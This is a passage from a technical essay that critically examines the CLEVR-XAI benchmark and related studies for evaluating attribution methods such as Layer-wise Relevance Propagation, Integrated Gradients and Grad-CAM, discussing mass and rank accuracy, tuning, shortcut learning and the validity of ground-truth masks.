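The premise that negative importance belongs outside the mask is also doubtful. In the 2025 study of language models, one measure counted a word as correct if its score was positive inside the mask, or zero or negative outside it. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation scored between 0.23 and 0.45 on this measure, below the 0.50 that random signs would give, although it did well on the others. Arras, Puri and colleagues concluded that the sign of a score does not reliably change at the edge of the mask.

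Quantus, an open-source toolkit with more than 35 measures for evaluating explanations, includes mass accuracy and rank accuracy. It defines mass accuracy as the share of positive importance that falls in the mask, whereas Arras and colleagues often squared both positive and negative scores. Quantus optionally takes absolute values, so two researchers can report different "mass accuracy" figures for the same map. Its developers caution that the measures' original authors have not verified its implementations.

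They also list the two measures under localisation, which concerns whether importance is centred on a region of interest, and treat faithfulness as a separate category. The localisation label is accurate, since neither formula contains a term for the model's behaviour.

### Resolution, object size and tuning

The network's small input size also affects the scores. Each pixel of the 128 by 128 image covers a patch 2.5 pixels high and 3.75 wide in the original. The extra border on the shrunken masks can raise mass accuracy but cannot lower it, because the total attribution stays the same and at least as much of it falls inside the mask. Rank accuracy can rise or fall because K grows too.

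Small objects are harder for an attribution map to match precisely. About half the pixels in a compact 40-pixel target lie on its outline, so a map that is off by one pixel scores noticeably lower.

Coarse maps have a bigger problem. The tested network reduces the image to a 7 by 7 grid before Grad-CAM is applied. Each cell corresponds to about 330 pixels of the input, while the average small target has 189 pixels. Even if Grad-CAM picked the right cell, much of the importance would fall outside the object. A low score may therefore reflect the map's resolution rather than a mistake about which object mattered.

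For every method and both measures, Arras and colleagues also picked the settings and pooling that scored highest on the simple questions, then reported those scores. They acknowledge that machine-learning researchers normally tune on one set of data and report results on another.

With nearly 40,000 questions, luck probably had little effect on which settings scored best. The larger concern is that someone explaining an ordinary model has no labelled objects to tune the settings on. SmoothGrad did best with 300 noisy copies of each image and a noise level of 0.05. With at most 100 copies and a noise level of 0.10 or more, as its inventors suggest, its mass accuracy would have been at least 0.10 lower and its rank accuracy at least 0.08 lower. Integrated Gradients scored only 0.27 on both measures when its blank image was black, the usual choice. A grey blank image worked much better on CLEVR's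 grey background.

Tuning also favours methods with more settings to adjust. SmoothGrad had four variants, five noise levels, four sample sizes and ten poolings, for up to 800 combinations, while Grad-CAM had a choice of three layers. Because of the tuning, the reported scores are close to the best each method can do on this task, and a user who relies on default settings should expect lower scores. Arras and colleagues kept the settings fixed for the complex questions, but this is only a partial check because those questions use the same 10,000 images.

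### Why a perfect method may score below 1

A completely faithful map can score below 1 on either measure. If a model recognises a cube by one corner, a faithful map highlights only that corner. Its mass accuracy would be 1, but its rank accuracy would be low.

Mass accuracy also falls if the model infers an object's shape partly from its shadow, because the masks exclude shadows. The masks exclude the pixels just outside an object's outline as well, but these may matter as much as those just inside, because an outline is a contrast between the object and its background.

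A higher score is therefore not always better. Suppose a tenth of a model's evidence came from a shadow. A faithful map would have a mass accuracy of 0.90, while a map that omitted the shadow would score 1.

Arras and colleagues tested how much this matters by repeating the comparison with questions about colour alone, because an object's colour is found only on the object itself. If shadows and outlines had been drawing importance away from the mask on other questions, scores should have been clearly higher on the colour questions. For the three best methods, they rose by no more than 0.02, so shadows and outlines seem to explain little of the shortfall, at least for those methods.

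They suspect that the model's uncertainty explains more of it, because scores were higher when the model was more confident. An uncertain model may use several objects, and a faithful map would then spread over all of them. It is still unknown whether any method could score 1 on the narrower masks.

An accurate attribution map can score close to 0 if the model based its answer on the wrong object. In one scene, the model answered "brown" when asked the colour of a yellow rubber ball. All the maps had a mass accuracy of 0.0 for the ball, and Arras and colleagues concluded that the model had based its answer on a small brown cylinder instead. For this reason, they score only the questions that the model answers correctly. But if the ball had also been brown, the model could have used the cylinder and still answered correctly, and the question would have stayed in the test with the ball as its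 mask.

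## What the comparison of ten attribution methods found

Every score in the 2020 comparison by Arras and colleagues comes from one trained network, which is tiny by today's standards.

The network is a copy of the Relation Network, a 2017 design for questions that involve comparing objects. Four layers shrink the image to a 7 by 7 grid of cells. The network then takes the cells two at a time, attaches a numerical summary of the question to each pair, and runs every pair through four more layers. It adds up the results, and three final layers choose one of the 28 answers. Judging by the layer sizes, the network has roughly half a million learned weights.

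The network's inventors had not released their code, so Arras and colleagues rebuilt it. Their copy answered 93.3% of CLEVR's test questions correctly, compared with the 95.5% that the inventors reported. It also answered 98.2% of the simple CLEVR-XAI questions correctly and 93.3% of the complex ones. They chose this design because it was among the best on CLEVR and used only common types of layer, so an unusual component was unlikely to distort the attribution maps.

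### Scores on the simple questions

Several of the ten methods are closely related. VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy gradient maps that SmoothGrad averages. Gradient × Input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. Deconvnet discards negative gradients, as Guided Backpropagation does, but ignores which units were active. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map.

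The table gives averages over the simple questions that the network answered correctly. Large targets are those that cover at least 1,000 pixels.

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Mass on any object | Mass accuracy, large targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Relevance Propagation | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
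| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Uninformative map | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.06–0.12 |

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation scored highest on both measures, and its scores varied less from question to question than those of most other methods. The plain gradient's scores varied widely. When the network correctly answered "metal" to a question about what a large cyan ball was made of, the gradient map for that answer had a mass accuracy of 0.10, compared with 0.97 for Layer-wise Relevance Propagation. On a question about a large block, the plain gradient scored 0.85, and Integrated Gradients scored 0.99, higher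 than Layer-wise Relevance Propagation at 0.94.

The methods differed in where they misplaced importance. The plain gradient put 34% of its importance on the background and 17% on the wrong objects, while Integrated Gradients put only 3% on the background but 26% on the wrong objects. Of the importance that fell on objects, both methods put roughly three quarters on the target. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation put nearly 90% there, and SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation each put just over 80%.

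The 26% counts as an error by Integrated Gradients when scored against the masks, but it could be accurate if the network used other objects to produce its answer.

Arras and colleagues describe the any-object score as a weak sanity check, because the background holds no information. Much of Integrated Gradients' score of 0.97 comes from the choice of blank image. The blank image that worked best had CLEVR's average colour, which is close to the grey of the floor. Because the method multiplies by the difference between the real image and the blank one, it gives most of the background little importance, almost regardless of what the network does there. With a black image instead, its mass accuracy was 0.27, which would have placed it eighth out of ten.

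Layer-wise Relevance Propagation depends on its settings too. The winning version passes back only positive contributions through the hidden layers. A common alternative that also counts negative contributions did very badly when Arras and colleagues applied it throughout the network, although it had worked well on text classifiers. Even the simplest version, which uses the positive-only rule in every layer, scored 0.80 for mass and 0.69 for rank, ahead of the other nine methods. The method's lead is therefore unlikely to come only from special tuning by the team, which includes Samek, one of its inventors.

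### Object size and confidence

Much of the ranking below first place depends on the size of the target. On large targets, the plain gradient overtook Integrated Gradients on mass accuracy, and Guided Backpropagation fell to eighth. Grad-CAM remained last on mass accuracy, but its rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55, level with the plain gradient. Its median rank accuracy over all targets was only 0.01, so it missed the target almost completely on about half the questions. Grad-CAM's coarse grid is poorly suited to small objects, which are the subject of about half the questions. Its last place therefore reflects the size of CLEVR's objects as well as any fault in how it weighs evidence.

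Scores also rose with the network's confidence. When Arras and colleagues kept only answers to which the network gave a probability above 0.99999, the mass accuracy of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation rose from 0.85 to 0.90, and its standard deviation fell from 0.17 to 0.09. Integrated Gradients rose from 0.71 to 0.75 and the plain gradient from 0.49 to 0.51. This fits the researchers' suspicion that the network draws on several objects when its confidence is low. But the network may also be more confident about large, unobstructed objects, which are easier for any map to highlight, and the published figures do not separate the two explanations.

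### Complex questions

These are the mass accuracies for five of the methods on the complex questions, with the settings unchanged:

| Method | Unique | Unique First-non-empty | Union | All Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Relevance Propagation | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Plain gradient | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
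| Grad-CAM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.34 |

The order is much the same as on the simple questions, and Arras and colleagues take this as a sign that both sets of questions are suitable for comparing methods. But the Unique mask is about twice the size of the Single Object mask, so an uninformative map would also score about twice as high. On rank accuracy, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation fell from 0.72 to 0.64, and Guided Backpropagation, at 0.50, caught up with Integrated Gradients, at 0.49.

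The first two masks give similar scores because they are usually identical. After the exclusions, they can differ only on existence questions. Comparing them with the Union mask is more informative because it adds the objects that passed one filter but failed a later one. A network that narrowed down candidates step by step, as the question program does, would plausibly give these objects extra weight.

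The averages show little sign that the network works through the question program's filters. Integrated Gradients put 27% of its importance on objects outside the First-non-empty mask, and about 63% of that fell on the rejected candidates. For Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, the proportion was about 58%. The rejected candidates make up about 57% of the pixels of those other objects, so importance spread at random over those objects would have given nearly the same result. This estimate is rough, because the pixel counts cover all the complex questions and the scores cover only some of them.

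### The clash with earlier tests

Arras and colleagues found "exactly the opposite" of what Adebayo and colleagues had found with their weight-randomization test. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM had passed that test, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM had failed it on every architecture and dataset.

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which ranked first on CLEVR-XAI, has also had poor results on this test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) randomized the weights of a photograph classifier from the top layer down, and the method's maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Arras and colleagues also discuss a 2020 result by Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, who argued that in several methods of this kind, including Layer-wise Relevance Propagation and Guided Backpropagation, the scores converge on a single pattern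 as they pass back through the layers. The map then depends very little on the upper layers, where the network makes its decision.

Remove-and-retrain tests also rank the methods differently from CLEVR-XAI. Hooker and colleagues found the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation no better than a random ranking. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran a similar test on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs. Removing the pixels that Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation ranked highest did not reduce the retrained network's accuracy until 70% of the image was gone. Grad-CAM, which came last on CLEVR-XAI, was among the best methods in this test.

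Arras and colleagues suspect that these tests are too far removed from the prediction being explained, because they change the network or its training data. They also suggest that the convergence Sixt and colleagues describe may matter mainly in very deep networks, whereas their own network has 12 layers. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither was tested directly. The published results being compared come from different networks, so we don't know whether the tests would disagree on the Relation Network itself.

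Some of the conflict disappears because the tests establish different things. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, treats the randomization test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. Passing it shows that a map depends on the weights, not that the map is accurate. Grad-CAM can therefore pass and still be too coarse to pick out a small sphere. The remaining conflict is over Guided Backpropagation, which failed this supposedly necessary test but did well on CLEVR-XAI.

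Yona and Greenfeld blame the choice of task. In causal terms, the task confounds the comparison of a trained network with a random one, because it affects both what the trained network learns and which images the test uses.

They used images of handwritten digits as well as their paired photographs. They drew a rectangle or a circle on some of the digit images, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify what had been added. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second. In another experiment, they erased the lower half of some digits and trained a network to detect the erasure. Even on an intact digit, the map for this network differed clearly from the map for a random network. They judged the maps by eye and printed only examples, but these are enough to show that Guided Backpropagation can respond to what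 a network has learned.

On the simple questions in CLEVR-XAI, Guided Backpropagation had a mass accuracy of 0.58. A method that finds the objects but ignores the question would score about 0.16, so Guided Backpropagation's maps must reflect how the network used the question, and at least on this network it was not behaving like an edge detector.

The critics still have a good case, because most people who want an attribution map have an ordinary classifier and photographs of single objects, the setting in which Guided Backpropagation failed. A map that would look the same for an untrained network cannot show what the trained one learned, even if it scores well on CLEVR. Yona and Greenfeld agree that a useful map must depend on the model, but they object that a carefully designed version of the test may be too easy to pass, since both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed theirs.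 Randomizing the Relation Network's weights and scoring the maps again would test this directly. If Guided Backpropagation depends on the learned weights, its score should fall from 0.58 to about 0.16 or lower.

The case for remove-and-retrain is weaker. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, altered attribution maps in ways that could not add information about the model, and this often improved the maps' scores. They traced the improvement to a bias towards blurry maps, which they found on three sets of images. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* had already suggested such a bias, and smoothing its own method's maps raised their scores to the level of Grad-CAM's. CLEVR-XAI is biased against blurry maps, because they spill over the edges of small targets. Grad-CAM produces blurry maps and Integrated Gradients does not, so the two tests would tend to disagree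 about these methods even if the two methods located the evidence equally well.

### The same design on language models

In 2025, Leila Arras and Wojciech Samek returned to the question with new co-authors, this time testing transformers. A transformer splits text into word pieces, or an image into patches. Its attention layers let each piece use information from the others, in proportions the network computes for each input. Arras, Puri and colleagues built their test from about 29,000 real sentences, using the verb's subject as the mask. The maps estimated how much each word piece contributed to the difference between the model's scores for the verb's singular and plural forms.

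The comparison included two versions of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation. The older one treats the attention strengths as fixed numbers, while AttnLRP also passes relevance back through the calculation that produced them. ALTI-Logit, a rival method, splits the output score into contributions from each layer and traces the attention layers' share back to the input words. It would need a substantial redesign to work on BERT. The table shows mass accuracy for the smaller model from each of three families.

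| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.260 | 0.318 | 0.387 |
| Layer-wise Relevance Propagation | 0.208 | 0.367 | 0.221 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.342 | 0.288 |
| Plain gradient | 0.245 | 0.255 | 0.151 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.095 | 0.152 | 0.183 |
| Random scores | 0.040 | 0.151 | 0.127 |

AttnLRP was best on BERT and Llama but third on GPT-2. The plain gradient was close behind the winner on BERT but not much better than random on Llama. This difference was larger when methods were judged by whether the subject was among the two highest-scoring words. The plain gradient then tied for first on BERT with 0.775 but scored 0.283 on Llama, where random scores reached 0.241. Rankings within a single model also depended on the measure. On GPT-2, ALTI-Logit beat Layer-wise Relevance Propagation by 0.867 to 0.738 on the two-word measure but was behind it on mass accuracy.

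Arras, Puri and colleagues say they cannot yet explain the differences, since the three families have mostly similar components. They also tested a larger model from each family, and the method with the highest mass accuracy was the same as for the smaller model, though its lead on GPT-2 shrank to 0.005. In this study, the best method depended more on the model's family than on its size.

### From convolutional networks to vision transformers

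The Relation Network processes images with convolutional layers, in which each unit takes input from a small neighbourhood of the picture, whereas many newer vision models are transformers. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 attribution methods on one convolutional network and seven transformer designs, using the same 1,000 photographs with outlined objects. They ranked the methods by their pointing game scores and compared the rankings for every pair of networks. The average correlation was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. It was 0.17 between the convolutional network, ResNet-50, and the larger of two EfficientViT models, which use a "linear" form of attention that needs less computation.

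These correlations probably overstate the disagreement. The target was a box around the object, and the boxes were so big that a random point hit them 61% of the time. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods that could run scored 0.92 or more, so their order depended on small differences.

Grad-CAM's decline is too large to dismiss in this way. It hit the box 98% of the time on ResNet-50 but only 55% on the larger EfficientViT, which is worse than a random point. Nishankar and colleagues also measured the share of importance inside the object's exact outline, which is the same measure as mass accuracy. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM tied with VarGrad for first among six methods, at 0.58. On the larger EfficientViT, it came last with 0.27, while VarGrad stayed first with 0.57. VarGrad still found the object, so the network probably had not just stopped using the object. Nishankar and colleagues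 think Grad-CAM declined because linear attention spreads information across the whole image before the layer from which Grad-CAM takes its map.

Cedro and Chlebus found a similar reversal with rank accuracy on photographs of pets. Grad-CAM came first of five methods on all nine convolutional networks and last on both transformers. The reversal may be partly an artefact of their taking the map from a normalization layer after the last transformer block. Nishankar and colleagues took theirs from the start of the last block, because on this type of transformer no gradient reaches the final grid of patches. With that choice, Grad-CAM had the best pointing score of all 13 methods on ViT-B/16, a design that both studies tested. Such decisions about how to adapt a method to a new architecture can change its rank as much as the architecture does.

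Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, the overall winner on CLEVR-XAI, was left out because its standard software would not run on the transformers. AttnLRP had suitable rules for only one of the seven, where it came fourth with a pointing score of 0.83. Nishankar and colleagues also acknowledge that their networks differ in size as well as design, with between 9 and 88 million weights, and that they ran the experiment with a single random seed.

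The CLEVR-XAI ranking therefore shows only that, on one trained Relation Network and with settings tuned to the masks, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation put more of its importance on the labelled objects than nine other methods did. With about 39,000 correctly answered simple questions, the gap between 0.85 and 0.49 is too large to be due to chance. But more questions do not make up for testing only one network, and even a second copy trained from a different starting point might change the order in the middle of the table.

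For someone with a different model, the ranking is a reasonable guide to which methods to try first, especially if the model is a small convolutional network. But it doesn't justify trusting the top-ranked method's maps without testing them on that model. The Guided Backpropagation result depends less on generalizing to other models, because one network is enough to disprove the claim that the method's maps never depend on what a network has learned.

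## From a correct answer to the objects the model used

A ranking of attribution methods by mass accuracy is also a ranking by faithfulness only if the following argument holds:

1. The true answer to the question depends on the labelled objects.
2. The model gave the true answer.
3. So the model used the labelled objects and little else.
4. A faithful attribution map puts most of its importance on what the model used.
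5. So a method whose maps put less importance on the labelled objects is less faithful.

Software can check the first two lines, except where people disagree about which objects to label. The other three are inferences. Arras and colleagues treat the third line as a reasonable assumption, writing that on a simple question the target object "must have triggered the model's response."

That assumption merges two kinds of ground truth that *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes. The first describes which features make a label correct, given how the data arise, and the second describes which features influence a particular model, even if it relies on a spurious correlation. CLEVR-XAI's masks are the first kind, but the benchmark uses them as the second.

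*Trustworthy Machine Learning* points out that a true explanation depends on both the input and the model. A CLEVR-XAI mask, however, would stay the same if someone replaced the Relation Network with a different model. If two models gave the right answer by using different objects, the mask would be wrong for at least one of them. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) makes the same objection to ground truth taken from datasets. *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth* (2019) argues that such tests assume a network cannot learn to use irrelevant objects.

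### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can answer correctly by luck. Material and size have only two values each in CLEVR, and many complex questions have a yes or no answer, so a random guess between the two options is right half the time. Lucky answers should therefore be about as common as wrong guesses. The Relation Network got 1.8% of the simple questions wrong, so even if all those errors were wrong guesses, it would have guessed correctly on only about another 1.8%. For the types of complex question kept in the comparison, lucky answers make up at most about 6%.

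A VQA model can also answer without using all of its input. Some models rely on language priors, answering from the wording of the question and making little use of the image. Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, describe this as a common problem even among leading systems. Other models ignore most of the question. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, studied a network that answered 61.1% of questions about photographs correctly. When they deleted every word except "color" from all the questions, the network kept more than half of its original accuracy. With empty questions, it kept 44.3% of that accuracy. They also replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated noun, such as "tweet" or "childhood", and 75.6% of the answers that had been correct stayed the same.

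Scoring only correct and confident answers doesn't remove such cases. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, trained a model on a reading test with four options per question, then blanked out the questions. The model kept 68.4% of its correct answers and 55.4% of its wrong ones, so filtering for correct answers would have slightly raised the share of questions the model could answer without reading them. When the answer stayed the same, the model's confidence usually fell by less than 0.1.

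A model is unlikely to do well on CLEVR if it ignores either the image or the question. Johnson and colleagues found that a model given only the question did no better than chance on colours. Each scene also comes with questions about different objects, so a network that ignored the question would get many wrong.

Shortcuts that are usually right are harder to rule out. Suppose a model answers a share s of the questions by a shortcut that is right with probability r, and answers the rest perfectly. Its error rate is then s(1 − r). With an error rate of 1.8%, s can be at most 0.018/(1 − r):

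| How often the shortcut is right | Largest share of questions it could answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6% |
| 80% | 9% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98.2% or more | 100% |

High accuracy therefore rules out heavy use of shortcuts that often give the wrong answer, but not of shortcuts that usually give the right one. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021), in *Right for the Right Concept*, planted shortcuts of the second kind in CLEVR scenes. They trained a convolutional network to sort images into three classes, one of which was scenes with a large cube and a large cylinder. In the training and validation images for that class, the large cube was always grey. The network reached 99.55% accuracy on the validation images but only 70.34% on test images in which the cube's colour varied. They planted a second shortcut in another class, where a small sphere was always metal, but it did not appear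 to cause the network any difficulty, which suggests that a network doesn't necessarily use every shortcut available.

The validation accuracy did not reveal the shortcut because the validation scenes contained it too. The Relation Network's 98.2% accuracy could miss a shortcut for the same reason, since CLEVR-XAI's scenes come from the same generator as the network's training scenes. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) argue more generally that tests based on where people expect a model to look confuse the correctness of the explanation with the correctness of the model. Their example is a network that recognises a baseball bat by the hitter and the glove.

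The best reply on behalf of CLEVR-XAI relies on how the scenes are made. Because the objects' attributes and positions are random, the floor and the objects other than the target contain almost no information about the answer to a simple question. The answer can be found only in the target and its immediate traces, such as a shadow or a reflection in a shiny neighbour. A network that is right 98.2% of the time must therefore usually be getting information from the target. This argument doesn't rely on attribution maps, and it makes a strong case that the network used the target on nearly all the simple questions.

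A correct answer to a complex question is weaker evidence that the model used the right objects, because random attributes don't remove every useful cue. One such question is "Is there anything else the same size as the metal sphere?" Objects come in two sizes, so with n other objects in the scene, the chance that none of them matches is 1/2ⁿ, which is 25% for two other objects and about 0.2% for nine. Johnson and colleagues balanced the answers, so roughly half of these questions should have the answer "no", and most of those must come from scenes with few objects. If scenes of three to ten objects are equally common, a model that answered "no" for scenes of up to four objects and "yes" for larger ones would be right about 77% of the time, without finding the sphere or comparing any sizes.

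The Relation Network can't be relying on that cue alone, since its accuracy was at least 94.2% on every type of question that Arras and colleagues kept. But by the same formula, a model with 94.2% accuracy could be answering up to a quarter of these questions by counting objects. For those questions, a faithful map would cover the whole scene, while the Unique mask contains only the sphere.

### Other objects that help

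Even when a network certainly used the target, it may have used other objects too. The argument holds only if the network used little else, and the randomness of CLEVR's scenes doesn't show that it did.

If someone asks what colour the small cube is and there are two cubes on the table, you would naturally look at both to see which is smaller. The second cube contains no information about the colour of the first, but it helps identify which cube the question is about. CLEVR's objects come in only two fixed sizes, so a network could avoid the comparison by learning how large a small cube looks at each position in the image, but nothing in its training discourages it from comparing the cubes.

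The Relation Network makes such comparisons easy because it pairs a grid cell that shows the target with each of the other 48. Some of those cells show other objects, which can raise or lower the score for an answer. Under the Single Object mask, any importance assigned to those objects counts as a mistake.

### The colour-question check

Arras and colleagues acknowledge that someone might challenge their assumption about the target, and they offer their test with colour questions as confirmation. On these questions, they argue, one can safely expect the importance to fall on the target. They tuned the methods again using only the colour questions and compared the new mass accuracies with the old ones:

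| Method | All simple questions | Colour questions only |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Relevance Propagation | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.09 |

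Because the scores changed so little, they concluded that the network "mainly focuses on the target object" on every type of question, and that the masks are valid ground truth.

This argument is circular as a demonstration of what the network uses. Its conclusion about the network rests on the attribution maps, but the benchmark is meant to test whether those maps show what the network used. A method that ignored the network's calculations and highlighted whichever object the question names would score the same on colour questions as on all the others, even if the network answered every shape question from shadows. Equal scores can therefore mean either that the network behaves the same way on both kinds of question or that the method does.

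Ju and colleagues describe a similar problem in other tests, where researchers in effect use one attribution method as the ground truth for another, so the result measures how alike the two methods are. Mudrakarta and colleagues avoided this problem when they used Integrated Gradients to find the words that mattered to their VQA network. They treated the attribution scores as a hypothesis, then changed the words and checked whether the answers changed.

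The colour check still has some value because the claim that the network must get the colour from the target doesn't depend on any map. The scores in the right-hand column therefore have better support than those in the left. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation still ranks first there and Grad-CAM last, so someone who distrusts the assumption about shape, size and material could use only the colour questions and find the same best and worst methods. But they would still have to assume that the network made little use of other objects.

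The direction of the change also varied by method. Scores rose by 0.06 for Guided Backpropagation and Deconvnet but fell by 0.05 for SmoothGrad. All the maps describe the same network, so if the scores measured only how much it relied on the target, they should have moved in the same direction.

Even the rise from 0.85 to 0.87 has another possible explanation. If a network answers a material question using the wrong object, it will still be right about half the time, and those correct answers will pass the filter. If it answers a colour question using the wrong object, it will be right only about one time in eight. The colour questions that pass the filter should therefore include fewer cases in which the network used the wrong object. Given the error rate of 1.8%, this could raise the average by up to about 0.016, which is most of the rise.

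### Several meanings of importance

Even if we knew exactly what the network used, the argument would still depend on a faithful map putting most of its importance there. Attribution methods define importance differently, so this requirement may not hold for all of them.

In a model simple enough to read directly, the score for the answer "metal" is 2x + y, where x is a measurement of the target object and y is a measurement of a neighbouring object. In one scene, x = 1 and y = 3. The table gives each object a single importance score, and its last column corresponds to mass accuracy.

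| Method | Importance of target | Importance of neighbour | Target's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Gradient × Input | 2 | 3 | 0.40 |
| Integrated Gradients, starting from x = 0, y = 3 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |

The three methods define importance differently, so none of them is wrong. Integrated Gradients assigns the neighbour zero importance only because the neighbour has the same value in the baseline as in the input. The benchmark would still rank the methods as if one were more faithful than another.

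Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, argue against searching for a single best attribution method because different methods explain slightly different things, such as a model's sensitivity or the relevance of a feature. They recommend using several methods to examine a model.

A test can favour an attribution method that alters words in the same way the test does. Ju and colleagues compared three methods on a classifier of film reviews. One deletes a word, one replaces it with likely alternatives, and one hides words behind a blank symbol. They then altered the words that each method ranked as most important and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. In the test with blank symbols, they altered the least important words instead. Each method did best on the test that matched it. The deleting method scored 0.541 when the test deleted words, against 0.477 for the runner-up, and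 the replacing method scored 0.391 against 0.378 when the test replaced them.

Reich and colleagues found that attribution methods disagreed widely on a VQA model that takes an image as a list of detected objects. They applied each method to the same model and questions, then compared the objects it ranked highest with those annotators had marked as relevant. On questions where a separate test suggested that the model did rely on the relevant objects, the match was 60.9% for the model's own attention weights, 29.8% for leaving out one object at a time, and 10.4% for Grad-CAM.

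Importance can also be negative, which makes "how much the model used an object" ambiguous. Half of an object's pixels might together add 4 to the score while the other half subtract 4. The object's total importance is then 0 if the evaluator keeps the signs and 8 if the evaluator ignores them. The network did process the object, but the object made no difference to the answer.

The definitions agree that a part of the image has no importance if changing it never affects the score. Its gradient is zero, and Mudrakarta and colleagues note that Integrated Gradients also gives it a score of zero. Differences in definition can therefore justify different ways of dividing importance among the things a network used, but not large scores on things that had no effect. Arras and colleagues ask only for the "major" part of the importance to fall on the target, which assumes little when the other objects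 play a small role, but they assume more when they use the exact shares to rank ten methods.

### When wrong labels change the ranking

Arras and colleagues acknowledge that the masks are imperfect but argue that they are good enough to compare methods. That would be true if label errors lowered every method's score by about the same amount, but a faithful method can lose more points than an unfaithful one.

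Suppose a network always answers correctly, using the target on 80% of the questions and a shortcut object on the other 20%. Method A is faithful and puts 95% of its importance on whichever object the network used. Method B puts 90% on the object the question names, whatever the network used. If A puts nothing on the target when the network takes the shortcut, it scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, while B scores 0.90. B scores higher even though it is wrong on every shortcut question, where a map would be most useful. With these numbers, B outscores A whenever the network uses the shortcut on more than about 5% of the questions.

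The same thing can happen without a shortcut. If a network takes 70% of its evidence from the target and 30% from an object it compares with the target, a faithful map scores 0.70. A method that exaggerates large attributions by squaring them would score 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 0.84.

These cases affect some parts of the published ranking more than others. Grad-CAM assigned 68% of its importance to the background of the simple scenes, which contains little the network could use except shadows. That would be inaccurate even if the ground truth were wrong about which objects the network relied on, so Grad-CAM's low score is good evidence that its maps are misleading for objects of this size.

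The order of the top two methods is much less certain. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation put 96% of its importance on objects, counting any object in the image, and Integrated Gradients put 97%, so their 0.14 gap on the target comes entirely from how they divided importance among the objects. We cannot tell from the masks which division matches the network.

The two methods might also respond differently to the same labelling error because they treat evidence against an answer differently. If the network uses a neighbouring object as such evidence, the positive-only version of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation will tend to leave that object out. Integrated Gradients gives it a negative score, which counts as importance if the evaluator squares the scores. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation would then have the higher mass accuracy, even though it gives a less complete account of what the network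 used.

Samek, who helped to build CLEVR-XAI, has since warned against comparing attribution maps with a ground truth outside controlled settings. He and Biecek list the search for a "true explanation" among the fallacies of their field. A map may differ from the ground truth because the model behaves badly, which is useful to know, and some decisions have several equally valid explanations. They give CLEVR-XAI as an example of a controlled setting where the comparison may be appropriate. This seems fair for the simple questions, especially those about colour, as long as small differences are not given much weight. It is harder to justify for complex questions, which can have both useful shortcuts and several sufficient sets of objects.

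Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, reject both comparing explanations with ideal ones and testing whether a model is sensitive to the inputs an explanation marks as important. They propose a measure that requires neither.

### The object and the reason

A method that correctly identifies the objects a network used still leaves out most of what people would call the reason for its answer. For the question "What material is the blue sphere?", the sphere is answer-relevant because the question program returns it. It is a used object if it affected the model's answer. The model's reason also includes which property of the sphere it used and what it did with that property.

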